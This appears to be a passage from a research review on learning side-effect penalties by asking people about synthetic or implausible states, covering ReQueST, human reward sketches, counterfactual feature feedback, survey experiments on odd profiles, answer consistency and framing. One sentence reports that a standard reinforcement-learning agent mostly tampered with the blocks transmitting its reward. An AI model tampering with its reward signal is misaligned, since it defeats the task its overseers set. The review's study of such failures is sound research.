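Each of the 81 people saw two images again at the end of the session, roughly six minutes after first seeing them. Their estimates of the proportions changed by a median of only 0.03. This seems hard to reconcile with the very inconsistent answers that Lang and Baum encountered.

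One explanation is the form of the answer. Someone who sees a blend as 52% "5" the first time and 49% "5" the second moves a slider by only 0.03, but she contradicts herself if she can only answer "5" or "7". Another explanation is that people disagreed with each other about the digits rather than with their own earlier answers; the account by Angluin and colleagues leaves this open. Both explanations matter for side-effect queries. An owner who is nearly indifferent about white may give steady ratings, such as 0 and then 0.5, but switch between "no objection" and "objection".

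The interface may have mattered too. Another 70 people judged blends of 249 pairs of photographs. From 11 blends of a pair, they picked the one they thought others would see as half and half. Some stepped through the blends in order, and some saw all of them shuffled on one screen. The choices were well away from the true midpoint in at least one version of the task for 101 pairs, but in every version for only nine. Collins and colleagues could not tell whether the versions differed because of the interface or because different people used each one.

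The design provides limited evidence about objections for two reasons. Participants guessed what other people would say, a common technique in such studies, whereas an owner answering a side-effect query reports what she herself minds. Answers about a blend can also be checked against its recipe, but an owner's answer about whether she minds white can't be checked in this way.

### A weight for realism

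Lang and Baum's program had no way to select clear images over blurred ones. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that can, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving.

Their motivating example has the same structure as the vase example. A train is heading towards some people, and the driver can divert it onto another track. In the common cases, one track is empty or there are fewer people ahead than on the other track. A driver who wants to minimize deaths and a driver who refuses to cause any would then do the same thing, so the learner can only tell them apart by asking about the rare case in which diverting the train kills a few people and saves more.

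ReQueST finds such cases as follows:

1. The agent acts at random in its training environment, and a generative model learns from the recordings what situations occur there and what each action leads to. The model can then produce new trajectories, together with an estimate of how likely each one is.
2. The program searches for trajectories that would be informative to ask about, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, which correspond to fixed rewards.
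3. The program repeats the search with the updated networks until the user is satisfied. Only then does the agent go to work, planning its actions with the learned rewards.

This is appealing for safety because the agent can ask about an accident without having one, except for any that happen during the random recordings.

A query can be informative in several ways, so ReQueST generates separate queries for each of four objectives. The first is to find trajectories on which the networks' predictions differ most. The second is to find those with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal bad behaviour that the networks wrongly score highly. The third is to find those with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger that would otherwise be rare. The fourth is to find trajectories unlike any the user has already labelled.

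Left alone, each objective can drift towards nonsense. ReQueST therefore picks the trajectory τ with the largest value of

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ)

where J is the score on the chosen objective, p is how likely the generative model considers the trajectory, and the weight λ sets how much realism counts. To see the effect, suppose J is 5 for the intact white vase and 1 for yet another broken vase like those the owner has already judged, and that log p is −8 for the first and −1 for the second. With λ = 0, the program asks about the white vase, because 5 is more than 1. With λ = 1, the totals are −3 and 0, so it asks about the ordinary one. The choice switches at λ = 4/7.

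An impossible state has a probability of zero, so its log p is minus infinity and any positive λ would exclude it. The white vase can be selected only if the generative model is slightly wrong about what can happen, or if the designer switches off the realism term.

#### Which weight worked best?

Reddy and colleagues tried different weights in three domains. In the strictest setting, λ = ∞, every state must follow from the one before according to the learned model.

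| Domain | Training and test | Best λ | What stood in for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Digits 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | Intermediate | A classifier that looks up the most similar labelled digits |
| Navigation on a square map | Starts in opposite corners | 0 | A rule that checks whether a position is in the goal, in the trap or in neither |
| Car racing, seen from above | The same | ∞ | A rule that separates new road, old road and off-road |

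No people took part in the work summarised in this table. The last column gives the reasons the results cannot settle how much strangeness people can tolerate.

In the digit experiment, the program searched for images on which its networks disagreed and produced digits that were ambiguous but coherent, a milder version of the blur between a 5 and a 7. The lookup classifier labels every such image, and always gives the same image the same label. Lang and Baum's experiment failed at the human labelling, a step that the digit experiment does not include.

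The navigation task was designed to produce the result it did. The agent starts training in the lower left corner and rarely gets near the trap in the upper right, but it starts the test next to the trap. Reddy and colleagues describe the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should perform best and λ = ∞ should not succeed. They tried only those two values. The check worked. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods limited to queries about trajectories from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

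The "unrealistic" queries in this task are also only mildly unrealistic. Each is a single step from the starting corner to another point on the map. That step may be over a hundred times longer than any the agent can take, but the destination is an ordinary place. The simulated user bases the label only on the destination, so the impossible jump doesn't affect it. A human might well wonder how the agent got there, just as the vase owner wonders who did the painting.

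In car racing, realistic queries worked best. Reddy and colleagues give two reasons for preferring them in domains of this kind: the test resembles the training, and people can find strange queries hard to interpret. Only the first could explain this result, because no person had to interpret the queries, though the second may also be true. They did find that the racing queries were incomprehensible even when λ was high, so they started each query from a real recorded frame and restricted how later frames could be formed. The finding that they were incomprehensible is informal, but it is the closest the study comes to a human judgement of the queries, and it suggests that a high λ does not guarantee images people can understand.

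When the test environment was the same as the training environment, synthetic queries did no better than real ones in the digit and navigation tasks, and sometimes did worse. Real queries are also at least as good for a vase robot that never leaves the first house.

### People scoring imagined video

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it has to eat three apples. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In another, the agent must not touch two red blocks that transmit its reward.

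Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe. A neural network learned from these recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions, so it could serve as a kind of simulator. Contractors then watched short clips of predicted video and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. Rahtz and colleagues call these curves reward sketches. Contractors first made 500 sketches of clips with random actions, then 200 of clips that the program had optimized for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

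In the arena with the cliff edge, ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than standard reinforcement learning. All the unsafe events that remained were mistakes by the contractors who recorded the exploration. A standard agent had to fall off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to, but it became better at the task, eating all three apples while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent mostly tampered with its reward, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

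People can watch video generated by a neural network and give answers good enough to keep an agent away from a cliff. This is the strongest practical evidence for asking about synthetic states, but how far it extends to objections depends on what the contractors who gave the answers were doing.

#### They had a rulebook

Contractors were instructed to draw a height of 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 7.5 for a closer one and 10 for one very near. They were to draw −10 as soon as the agent came close to the edge or to a red block, and no height between −10 and 0 was allowed.

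A contractor who follows these rules measures distances on a screen. She doesn't need an opinion about apples or cliffs, and Rahtz and colleagues did not ask for one. An owner who judges a white vase has no table of heights to consult, and if the designer gave her one, he would learn nothing from her answers except what he had written in it.

The simulator often produced blurry frames. Apples appeared and disappeared, and over long stretches a scene could turn into a jumble of colours. The rulebook told contractors that such blur and distortion were normal and that they should draw 0 if they could not tell what was happening. It also told them to ignore an apple that was too distorted to be sure of and, if an apple vanished and came back, to treat it as new.

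These rules are sensible, and they probably prevented many objections that the images were odd, since nobody had to decide what a half-transparent apple was worth. But a 0 can now mean either "I see a plain wall" or "I have no idea what this is", and the learner treats both the same. This does little harm with apples. But if the owner gave 0 to every picture of a vase that she could not make out, the learner would treat whatever those pictures were meant to show as something she does not mind.

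#### How consistent were the sketches?

Rahtz and colleagues report that the height for a given situation could vary between sketches even with fixed rules. They attribute this partly to the contractors' diligence, but mostly to the difficulty of judging distances consistently in poor video.

The variation affected the agent because the researchers had added a bonus to the learned reward. The agent received this bonus when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell sharply, which was supposed to mean that it had just eaten an apple. A reward of 0.7 is a height of 7 on the contractors' scale, so if the learned reward for a nearby apple was 6.5 on that scale instead of 7.5, the agent could eat the apple and receive no bonus. A penalty with a threshold would be similarly sensitive. In the first house, the robot smashes the vase if the penalty falls below 6, the value of the shortcut, so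 small differences in rating matter most near 6.

There is no figure for agreement between judges because a single contractor drew all the sketches in each round. This is efficient and avoids mixing different people's scales, but it means nobody can separate the contractor's habits from the facts about the video.

The researchers also cleaned the data by training a small model on the sketches, correcting any errors in those that fitted worst, and repeating this until they found no more problems. This is good practice for apples, because a sketch that breaks the rules is wrong, but it would be risky for objections. If an owner minds white vases because of something that happened in her family, her answer will fit worst, and a designer who "corrects" it removes the information he wanted to collect.

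#### The porcelain cup

Rahtz and colleagues mention a limitation that applies directly to vases. Their method relies to some extent on nearly unsafe states, such as standing close to an edge, where a warning score can steer the agent away in time. Some dangers have no such margin. Their example is a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the grip opens. They suggest training the simulator on something cheap, such as plastic cups, in the hope that it generalizes to porcelain. Human judges would then be watching simulated footage of an accident of a kind missing from the simulator's training data, and they would have no way to tell whether a strange-looking break was the simulator's mistake.

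Rahtz and colleagues expected progress in image generation to produce more faithful simulators. Sharper video would fix unnatural appearances, such as the blur and the shimmering apples, but it would not solve the problem of unreachable states. It might even make that problem worse, because people who would dismiss a blurred patch of white as a fault in the picture could look at a flawless video of the owner's vase in white and think somebody had changed it.

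### Saying which differences do not matter

The contractors scored what they saw. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a feature should matter to the robot at all, which is closer to the question about the white vase.

The motivating case is a household robot that can fetch ceramic mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. If she sees the glass object as just another mug, the designer can teach the robot to ignore the material by training it on copies of one demonstration that differ only in material. If she considers it a cup, the material is part of what she asked for. Only she knows which she meant, and she may not realize that the material caused the crash.

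The method takes the scene in which the robot failed and searches for the smallest change, such as a different colour or shape, that would have led the robot to act as the user wanted. She sees the failure and the imagined success side by side, and says whether the changed feature is relevant to her.

#### Twenty people and twelve tasks

Peng and colleagues tested this in person with 20 participants, who each did 12 tasks, giving 240 responses. Some tasks took place on simple maps with coloured goals, keys and doors. Others used a simulated robot arm that moves objects on a table. The objects had 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours.

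In a pilot with the robot arm, five people tried to name the relevant features without seeing any altered scenes, and none did better than chance. Two included too many features because they were unsure how the features affected the robot and wanted to be safe. The other three included too few. For the task of putting an object on a blue pan, they chose the colour but forgot the shape, because it did not occur to them that the target might not be a pan. An owner asked in the abstract what she minds about vases could make either mistake, but a picture of a white vase would at least show her that colour can vary.

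In the main experiment, people identified the cause of the robot's failure significantly more often when they saw the altered scene, in all three domains. The gain was largest for the robot arm, which had the most features to choose from. Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as between different subjects, but their procedure has participants answer first without the altered scene and then with it. If the same people did both, some of the improvement could come from having a second look rather than from the altered scene.

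The most relevant result for side effects is how well participants judged whether a feature should matter to the task, rather than whether it caused the robot's failure. When the feature should matter, as colour does in "go to the blue object", participants correctly rejected the altered version, such as one with a red object, 79% of the time.

The remaining 21% are worrying because they accepted a difference that the task ruled out. The equivalent mistake for a side-effect penalty is an owner telling the robot that she does not mind a change when she does, which leads to broken vases rather than excessive caution. Participants' answers did differ significantly between tasks where the feature was supposed to matter and tasks where it was not.

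#### From answers to the robot

Peng and colleagues found that more accurate feedback also improved their agents' performance on new tasks. They retrained the agents to ignore a feature, using feedback that matched the accuracy of people who either had or had not seen the altered scenes. The agents did better when the feedback was as accurate as that of people who had seen the scenes.

The researchers used the correct feature as often as participants had identified it and a random feature the rest of the time, rather than retraining an agent on each participant's own answers. This shows how much accuracy helps if mistakes are random. But the mistakes in the pilot had a pattern, and patterned mistakes could do more harm, for instance if nearly everyone forgot about shape.

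The researchers set the goals in this experiment, as they had set the scoring rules in the apple experiment. Participants worked out what "go to the blue object" implies about colour, so the 79% is meaningful because their answers could be compared with a correct one. It measures how well people apply a stated goal to an altered scene. Participants did not have to discover a preference of their own, and the figure does not show how often two people would agree when there is no correct answer.

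#### How strange were the scenes?

The altered scenes were fairly plausible. A goal changed from blue to red, a key changed colour, or an extra object appeared on the table. The simulator could produce every version directly, so none had the blurs of mixup or the shimmering apples of the learned simulator. Participants had also seen the full range of features and an example of each kind of change before they began. Peng and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the scenes' plausibility, so there is no way to check whether accuracy was lower for stranger scenes.

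A coloured square on a map has no usual colour, history or owner, so someone who sees it in red has no reason to ask what happened to the blue one. A vase owner who sees a picture of her own vase in white does have reason to ask what happened to the original, so 79% probably overestimates how often she would apply even a clearly stated goal correctly to that picture.

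## Are answers less consistent when a case combines features that do not go together?

Social scientists have for decades asked people about odd combinations of features, usually described in words. Their studies cover topics such as pay, politics and immigration, with odd cases such as lawyers without a degree and refugees from France. Like the designer of a side-effect penalty, they want to know which features people care about when several usually occur together.

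### Surveys that mix features at random

In a factorial survey, respondents read short descriptions of invented people or situations, known as vignettes, and rate each one. The researchers choose features such as age, occupation and income, and vary them independently. *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples* (Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues, 2011) traces the method to a 1951 dissertation by Peter Rossi, who wanted to measure how much each feature contributes to a social judgement. A conjoint experiment is similar, but usually shows two profiles side by side in a table and asks the respondent to choose one.

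If a survey contains equal numbers of all four vases, including the intact white one and the broken one that is blue all over, breakage and colour are uncorrelated, and the researcher could estimate w_b and w_c separately. If she removes both of these odd types to avoid puzzling respondents, she can again recover only the sum of the two weights. If she removes only the broken blue vase, she can still separate the weights, but she needs 50% more answers to estimate w_b equally well.

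Many researchers remove odd cases anyway, because they fear that respondents will stop taking the survey seriously. They disagree about which cases to remove. Sauer and colleagues, who asked 1,634 adults in Germany about fair pay, dropped doctors without a university degree as illogical. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig (2009), in *Komplexität von Vignetten, Lerneffekte und Plausibilität im Faktoriellen Survey*, kept lawyers without a degree and dropped only cases they considered logically impossible, such as a person with no work experience who has been with the same firm for years.

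### The lawyer without a degree

Auspurg and colleagues kept the odd cases to see how they affect people's answers. In an online survey, 460 students gave 3,480 ratings of invented workers' pay. Each student saw seven or ten workers, with net incomes between €250 and €15,000 a month, and rated each income from 1 (unfairly low) through 6 (fair) to 11 (unfairly high). About half the students saw five features per worker and the rest saw twelve.

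To decide which workers were implausible, the researchers used about 60 earlier interviews in which members of the public had tried out the same descriptions. Descriptions of lawyers without any training had annoyed people. The researchers therefore counted as implausible any worker who lacked a qualification that the job requires or that people in it nearly always have, which applied to 22.5% of the descriptions. Under a second definition, a worker was implausible if their income differed from the real average for the occupation by at least €3,000, as with a hairdresser earning €15,000 a month.

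The descriptions came in random order, so some students saw their first implausible worker early and others late. The researchers compared the ratings students gave before that point with those they gave from then on. The figures show how far each feature moved the rating. A negative number means students thought the worker deserved more.

| Feature | Why the case was implausible | Before the first such case | From that case onwards |
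|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational qualification, compared with none | Qualification | −0.97 | −0.57 |
| University degree, compared with none | Qualification | −1.39 | −0.78 |
| Each extra €100 of income | Income | 0.161 | 0.055 |

The effect of a degree fell by 43% and the effect of income by two thirds. Both changes were statistically significant, while the change for vocational qualifications was borderline. Auspurg and colleagues conclude that implausible cases lead people to take fewer features into account. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, since the clashing features had less effect but still counted, and the other features kept their influence.

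This was the opposite of what the sociologist Michael Faia had predicted in 1980. He expected respondents to treat the survey as an intelligence test, look for the anomalies and concentrate on the features that caused them. Auspurg and colleagues suggest that respondents instead took those features less seriously, but they call this explanation ad hoc and ask for replications.

The same discount would affect a side-effect query only if the owner minds the colour. The original owner, who has no objection to white, would still report zero. Suppose a different owner has true weights w_b = 6 and w_c = 4. If she discounts colour by 43% because a white version of her vase seems silly, she reports an objection of about 2.3 instead of 4. The learner then sets w_b too high, at 7.7, and w_c too low. The discount makes her answer too low, whereas an objection to oddness would make it too high.

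The limits of the rating scale give reason to doubt the income result. Before the first implausible case, every €100 moved the rating by 0.161 points, which would add up to nearly 24 points over the full range of incomes, on a scale only 10 points long. The estimated effect therefore had to shrink once extreme incomes appeared, even if nobody's view of pay had changed. Auspurg and colleagues mention that a closed scale can cut off extreme answers, and that implausible cases may provoke more of them.

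The result for qualifications avoids this problem, but the ratings "from that case onwards" include the implausible cases themselves. A student might reason that anyone who practises law without a degree must be unusually good at it, and apply that reasoning only to that lawyer. The comparison therefore does not show whether students changed how they rated the ordinary workers who came later.

#### Were the answers less consistent?

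Auspurg and colleagues measured consistency as the share of variation in ratings that the features explained. This share rose from 44% to 48% when they defined implausibility by qualification and fell from 56% to 52% when they defined it by income. Students left only 1.9% of the descriptions unrated, and only 23 of the 558 people who opened the survey quit while rating them.

They warn against reading too much into consistency, because a survey can get more consistent answers when people think less. Someone who looks only at income, for example, is easy to predict. An owner who says "fine" to every picture of a vase would also look perfectly consistent.

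Adding more features to a description also weakened the effect of a single feature, much as implausibility did. The effect of a degree shrank from −1.13 with five features to −0.62 with twelve, or to −0.83 once the analysis allowed for the extra features.

### What people looked at, and what they chose

Bansak and Jenke (2025), in *Odd Profiles in Conjoint Experimental Designs*, ran a more thorough test with 147 people, using an eye-tracker that recorded 60 times a second where each person was looking on the screen. Participants made 60 choices between two political candidates and 60 between two immigrants seeking residency in the United States. For each choice, a table described the two people by eight attributes.

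The 60 choices came in four blocks of 15, in random order:

- a normal block had no odd combinations;
- an incongruent block had unusual but reasonable ones, such as an immigrant woman who worked in construction;
- a nonsensical block had generally implausible ones, such as a medical doctor who had never gone beyond an undergraduate degree;
- a combined block had both kinds.

Outside the normal block, the chance that a profile contained at least one odd combination ranged from 35% to 79%, depending on the block and the topic.

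Bansak and Jenke preregistered predictions in opposite directions. Odd profiles might hold people's attention because they take effort to understand, or lose it because they make the survey look careless. People might also look longer at the clashing attributes or skip them.

Odd combinations of features in a profile had little effect on how much attention people paid to it. Bansak and Jenke ran 36 tests, one for each combination of block, topic and measure of attention. In every test, attention changed by less than 0.04 standard deviations when the number of odd combinations rose by one standard deviation, which is at most about one extra combination. Five effects were statistically significant, all of them small increases in how often people's eyes settled on the profile. The largest was about 0.6 of an extra look per additional odd combination.

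Effects for single attributes were somewhat larger, up to 0.16 standard deviations for candidates and 0.04 for immigrants, but even 0.2 is small by a common rule of thumb. The significant effects also differed in direction. People looked slightly more at a candidate's age when it could be part of an odd combination, and slightly less at the candidate's previous profession.

#### The choices

Attention matters to a designer only if it changes people's answers. Researchers usually summarize a conjoint experiment with the average marginal component effect, which measures how much more likely people are to choose a profile when one attribute takes one value instead of another, averaged over everything else in the table. If oddness makes people discount an attribute, as Auspurg and colleagues found, that attribute's effect should be smaller in odd profiles.

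Bansak and Jenke compared profiles that had many odd combinations with profiles that had few, and found no systematic difference in any attribute's effect. When they compared the normal block with the nonsensical one, the only significant differences involved values they had swapped to create the odd combinations, such as a doctor in place of a janitor. Those differences may only reflect how people feel about doctors and janitors.

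Bansak and Jenke also ran a test that bears directly on side-effect queries. If people object to strangeness itself, they should reject profiles more often as the number of odd combinations grows, even after adjusting for the attributes themselves. The number of odd combinations had no significant effect in any version of the analysis, and some estimates were positive while others were negative. This is the best evidence so far against a general objection to oddness, although Bansak and Jenke did not preregister the analyses of choices within blocks.

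The sample was narrow. About two thirds of the participants were students at one American university and the rest lived nearby, half were 26 or younger, and 79% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Bansak and Jenke argue that such people, sitting in front of an eye-tracker, pay more attention than ordinary respondents and should therefore have reacted more to odd profiles. But people who come to a laboratory for $20 may also tolerate odd profiles that would irritate someone answering at home.

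### Why do the two studies disagree?

| | Auspurg and colleagues | Bansak and Jenke |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A rating of one person's pay | A choice between two people |
| Oddest cases | A lawyer without training, a senior manager on €250 a month | A doctor without a graduate degree |
| Comparison | Before and after the first odd case | More and fewer odd combinations, odd and normal blocks |
| People | 460 students, online | 147 people, mostly students, in front of an eye-tracker |
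| Result | Clashing features counted for less | No consistent change |

Whether people rate or choose probably explains a good deal. Choices, unlike ratings, can't reach the top of a scale. Someone put in a harsher mood by an absurd case may rate everything lower, but she will still choose the profile she prefers. The questions also require different comparisons. Judging whether €250 is fair pay for a manager means comparing the income with the job, so a clash between them is hard to miss. A voter who only wants to know a candidate's position on gun control can ignore the candidate's other features.

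Another possible explanation is that odd profiles have a lasting effect. Everyone in Bansak and Jenke's experiment saw all four blocks, so someone who learned to distrust the education row in a nonsensical block might have kept distrusting it in the normal one. That would hide the change that Auspurg and colleagues report. Bansak and Jenke therefore repeated their analysis of attention using only the first block each person saw, and tested whether reactions built up as people saw more odd profiles. They found no meaningful effect in either check.

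The degree of oddness may matter too. A doctor without a graduate degree is easier to accept than a senior manager who works full time for €250 a month, and Bansak and Jenke concede that not every respondent will have found every combination odd. Both studies relied heavily on students, who are used to tests. In the larger German survey, Sauer and colleagues found that less educated respondents became less consistent when they rated many vignettes. The survey left out illogical cases, so it did not test whether those respondents would also struggle with odd ones.

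Bansak and Jenke's evidence is stronger overall, because they compared odd and ordinary profiles in several ways and the scale may have produced part of the German result. However, their outcome is further from a side-effect penalty, because a learner estimating w_c needs information about how strongly the owner objects, and a rating provides more of it than a choice does.

Neither study tests a physically impossible state. Auspurg and colleagues removed descriptions of logically impossible workers before their study began. The odd cases in both studies break social rules, which people can imagine someone getting around, for instance with a forged certificate. People have no similar way to explain how a robot could knock over a blue vase and leave it whole and white. The invented workers and candidates were also strangers, so respondents had no real version of them to compare with the descriptions.

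### Reading one row at a time

Bansak and Jenke conclude from their results that if contradictions between attributes hardly affect people, people probably don't think much about how the attributes fit together. People seem to weigh each attribute separately.

A contrastive query requires people to weigh features separately, because the subtraction treats the penalty as a plain sum. People who do this may also not ask who painted the vase, since that question occurs only to someone who considers "your vase" and "white" together and notices that they clash.

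The evidence that respondents weigh each feature separately is indirect, because respondents who noticed every contradiction and ignored it would produce the same results. Eye movements provide some further evidence. A person who reads down one profile is presumably forming a picture of the whole, while one who reads across a row is comparing the profiles on a single feature. Odd combinations did little to change how people searched. The German result, if it is genuine, is evidence against separate weighing, because a student can discount a lawyer's missing degree as absurd only after comparing it with the job.

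Separate weighing could also hide an interaction between condition and colour that the designer needs to know about. Suppose that 3 of the 10 points in the owner's objection to her broken vase come from white splinters on the pale carpet, so her objection to a broken vase that stayed blue would be only 7. She reads a table with one row for condition and one for colour. She answers 0 for the intact white vase. For the broken blue one, she reads "broken" and gives her usual 10. The two answers add up to 10, the same as her objection to the real accident, so they pass the designer's check. The learner then penalizes broken blue glass at 10 instead of 7.

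Bansak and Jenke suspect that people outside a survey sometimes consider attributes together, which makes it puzzling that conjoint results match real-world outcomes as closely as they do. The table format may partly explain why survey respondents consider attributes separately, since it gives each attribute its own row, whereas a photograph of a white vase shows colour, shape and condition all at once.

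### How often do people change an ordinary answer?

No one in either study was asked the same question twice, so the studies don't show whether people contradict themselves more on odd cases. Testing this would first require measuring how often people contradict themselves on normal ones.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a medical dilemma to measure how consistent people's answers are. Participants saw two invented patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 such decisions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred, with the patients and their features in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognize them.

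The larger of two studies analyzed answers from 52 people. On three easy repeated pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less. On three controversial pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 answered each repeated pair the same way every time.

A designer who asks someone the same question twice would see contradictions more often than these percentages suggest. If she gives her usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%, even if nothing about the question is strange.

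Boerstler and colleagues also report that, in earlier research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), 8% to 20% of participants changed sides when asked again about dilemmas that involved sacrificing some people to save others.

#### Close calls

The best predictor of inconsistent answers was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used all of a person's answers to estimate how much priority she gave to each patient, and people changed their minds more when the two priorities were nearly equal. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much, because one of the easy pairs differed in as many features as the controversial ones. Haste does not seem to be the cause either. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1.

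If the designer makes an owner who doesn't care about colour choose between a white vase and a blue one, her answer may vary each time she is asked, which would suggest that she values the two equally.

Such indifference also makes the effect of implausibility hard to measure. If the owner keeps changing her answer about the white vase, she may be confused by an impossible object or indifferent to its colour. A fair test would compare the consistency of her answers about the vase with that of her answers about an ordinary choice that is just as close for her, such as between two cushions she likes equally. None of these researchers made this comparison.

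The kidney study did contain one kind of impossible case. In two of the 60 pairs in each session, one patient would gain a negative amount of life from the transplant, such as minus one decade. Boerstler and colleagues call this value impossible and used it as an attention check, assuming that anyone paying attention would choose the other patient. They discarded every session in which a participant failed the check. The answer is obvious because losing ten years is bad however the case is interpreted. The answer for an intact white vase is not obvious in this way, so a designer can't assume that a surprising answer comes from a careless owner.

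#### Across sessions

Small inconsistencies in a person's answers add up when a learner builds a model from those answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of the pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on 89%, so some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Even so, a designer who interviewed the owner twice could get two noticeably different penalties.

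*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

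More detailed descriptions may make answers more consistent. Auspurg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which students rated the same vignettes on three occasions, and their ratings were more stable when the vignettes had eight features than when they had five. One explanation is that people who get too little information make up the rest, and may make up something different each time. An owner who has to guess how her vase turned white could also guess differently in each session.

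Keswani and colleagues found that about half of their participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They suggest that people may have grown tired and kept to whatever mattered most to them, or may have worked out what they think and stopped considering the rest. A learner should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from settled views, but the choices look the same in both cases. If an owner objects to white in her first session and not in her fifth, the designer can't tell from her answers alone whether she has stopped minding the colour or stopped thinking about it.

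## How much do wording and presentation change the answer?

An owner who gives the same answer in every session may still give a different one when the designer rephrases the question. Researchers call this a framing effect if only the wording or presentation has changed and the facts described are the same. Even the short question about the white vase involves several choices:

| What the designer chooses | One version | Another version |
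|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "Would you object to a white vase here?" | "Would you object if your blue vase turned white?" |
| Gain or loss | "Four of your ten vases would stay blue." | "Six of your ten vases would lose their blue." |
| Form of answer | Yes or no, or a rating from 0 to 10 | A choice between a white vase and a blue one |
| States shown | The white vase alone | The white vase beside the blue one |
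| Medium | A sentence | A picture |
| Order | Colour first, then breakage | Breakage first, then colour |

### What is the change a change from?

The starting point matters especially for side effects because a side effect is a change from some baseline. A penalty formula includes an explicit baseline, but the owner compares the state with whatever the question brings to mind, so the wording sets her baseline.

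Suppose she gives her room 10 points with the vase intact in either colour, 4 with an empty table and 0 with shards on the table. Her objection to a change is the number of points it loses her. If the designer asks whether she would mind the robot breaking her vase, she compares the shards with the intact vase and answers 10. If he shows her a table with shards on it and asks whether she objects, she may compare the shards with an empty table and answer 4. A learner that sets w_b to 4 will let the robot smash the vase for a shortcut worth 6.

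The owner also has to judge the outcome against the same baseline that the penalty uses. Suppose a vase will fall off a conveyor belt unless the robot lifts it away. Asking "Would you mind if the robot moved your vase?" prompts the owner to compare the result with the vase standing on the belt, while asking "Would you mind if the robot stopped your vase from falling?" prompts her to compare it with what would happen if the robot did nothing. An owner who dislikes machines moving her things might answer yes to the first question, and a penalty based on that answer could make the robot leave the vase to fall.

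The best-known framing experiment shows how strongly a baseline can affect people's choices. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The other version described the same programmes by how many people would die, which changed the implied baseline from 600 deaths to none. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 72% chose the certain programme in the first version and 22% in the second. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains that this violates descriptive invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

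Later studies have reproduced the effect, though it seems to be smaller. *To save or lose?* (2022) tested a variation of the problem on 102,830 people in 49 countries and found the effect in every country. The average effect size was h = 0.612, compared with about 1.05 for the original percentages, where h measures the difference between two proportions. An h of 0.612 is equivalent to 65% of people choosing the certain programme in one version and 35% in the other. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) also reproduced the effect, and found that whether a result repeats depends more on the effect being studied than on the sample or setting. A designer is therefore unlikely to avoid this effect by asking different people.

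Another problem from Tversky and Kahneman's article concerns the size of a loss relative to its surroundings. People decided whether to go to another branch of a shop to save a fixed amount on one of two items. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a catalogue entry listing replications of the article, reports a version from *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018). Among its 7,228 participants, 49% of those who could save on the cheap item would make the trip, compared with 32% of those who could save on the expensive one. An owner might likewise object more to losing a vase if it is described as "one of your two vases" rather than "one of the forty ornaments in the room".

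These experiments measured choices about programmes and shopping trips, so a designer cannot use them to estimate how many points a loss wording would add to an objection. But they show that two accurate descriptions of the same simple case can lead to different answers, even in a large sample.

### Ratings and choices

Developers of language models face the same choice between formats when they ask people to judge a model's responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs. They checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. Ratings and comparisons disagreed in 59% of 500 cases.

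That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because in 45% of cases one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of cases, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

People disagreed about as much when the format stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is about 63%. Since different people may have rated and compared the responses, much of the apparent effect of format may be ordinary disagreement between people.

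The annotators' explanations suggest that format still had some influence. In one case, people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them individually marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Similarly, an owner could rate a white vase by whether it counts as damage, but choose between a white vase and a blue one by which would look better on her table.

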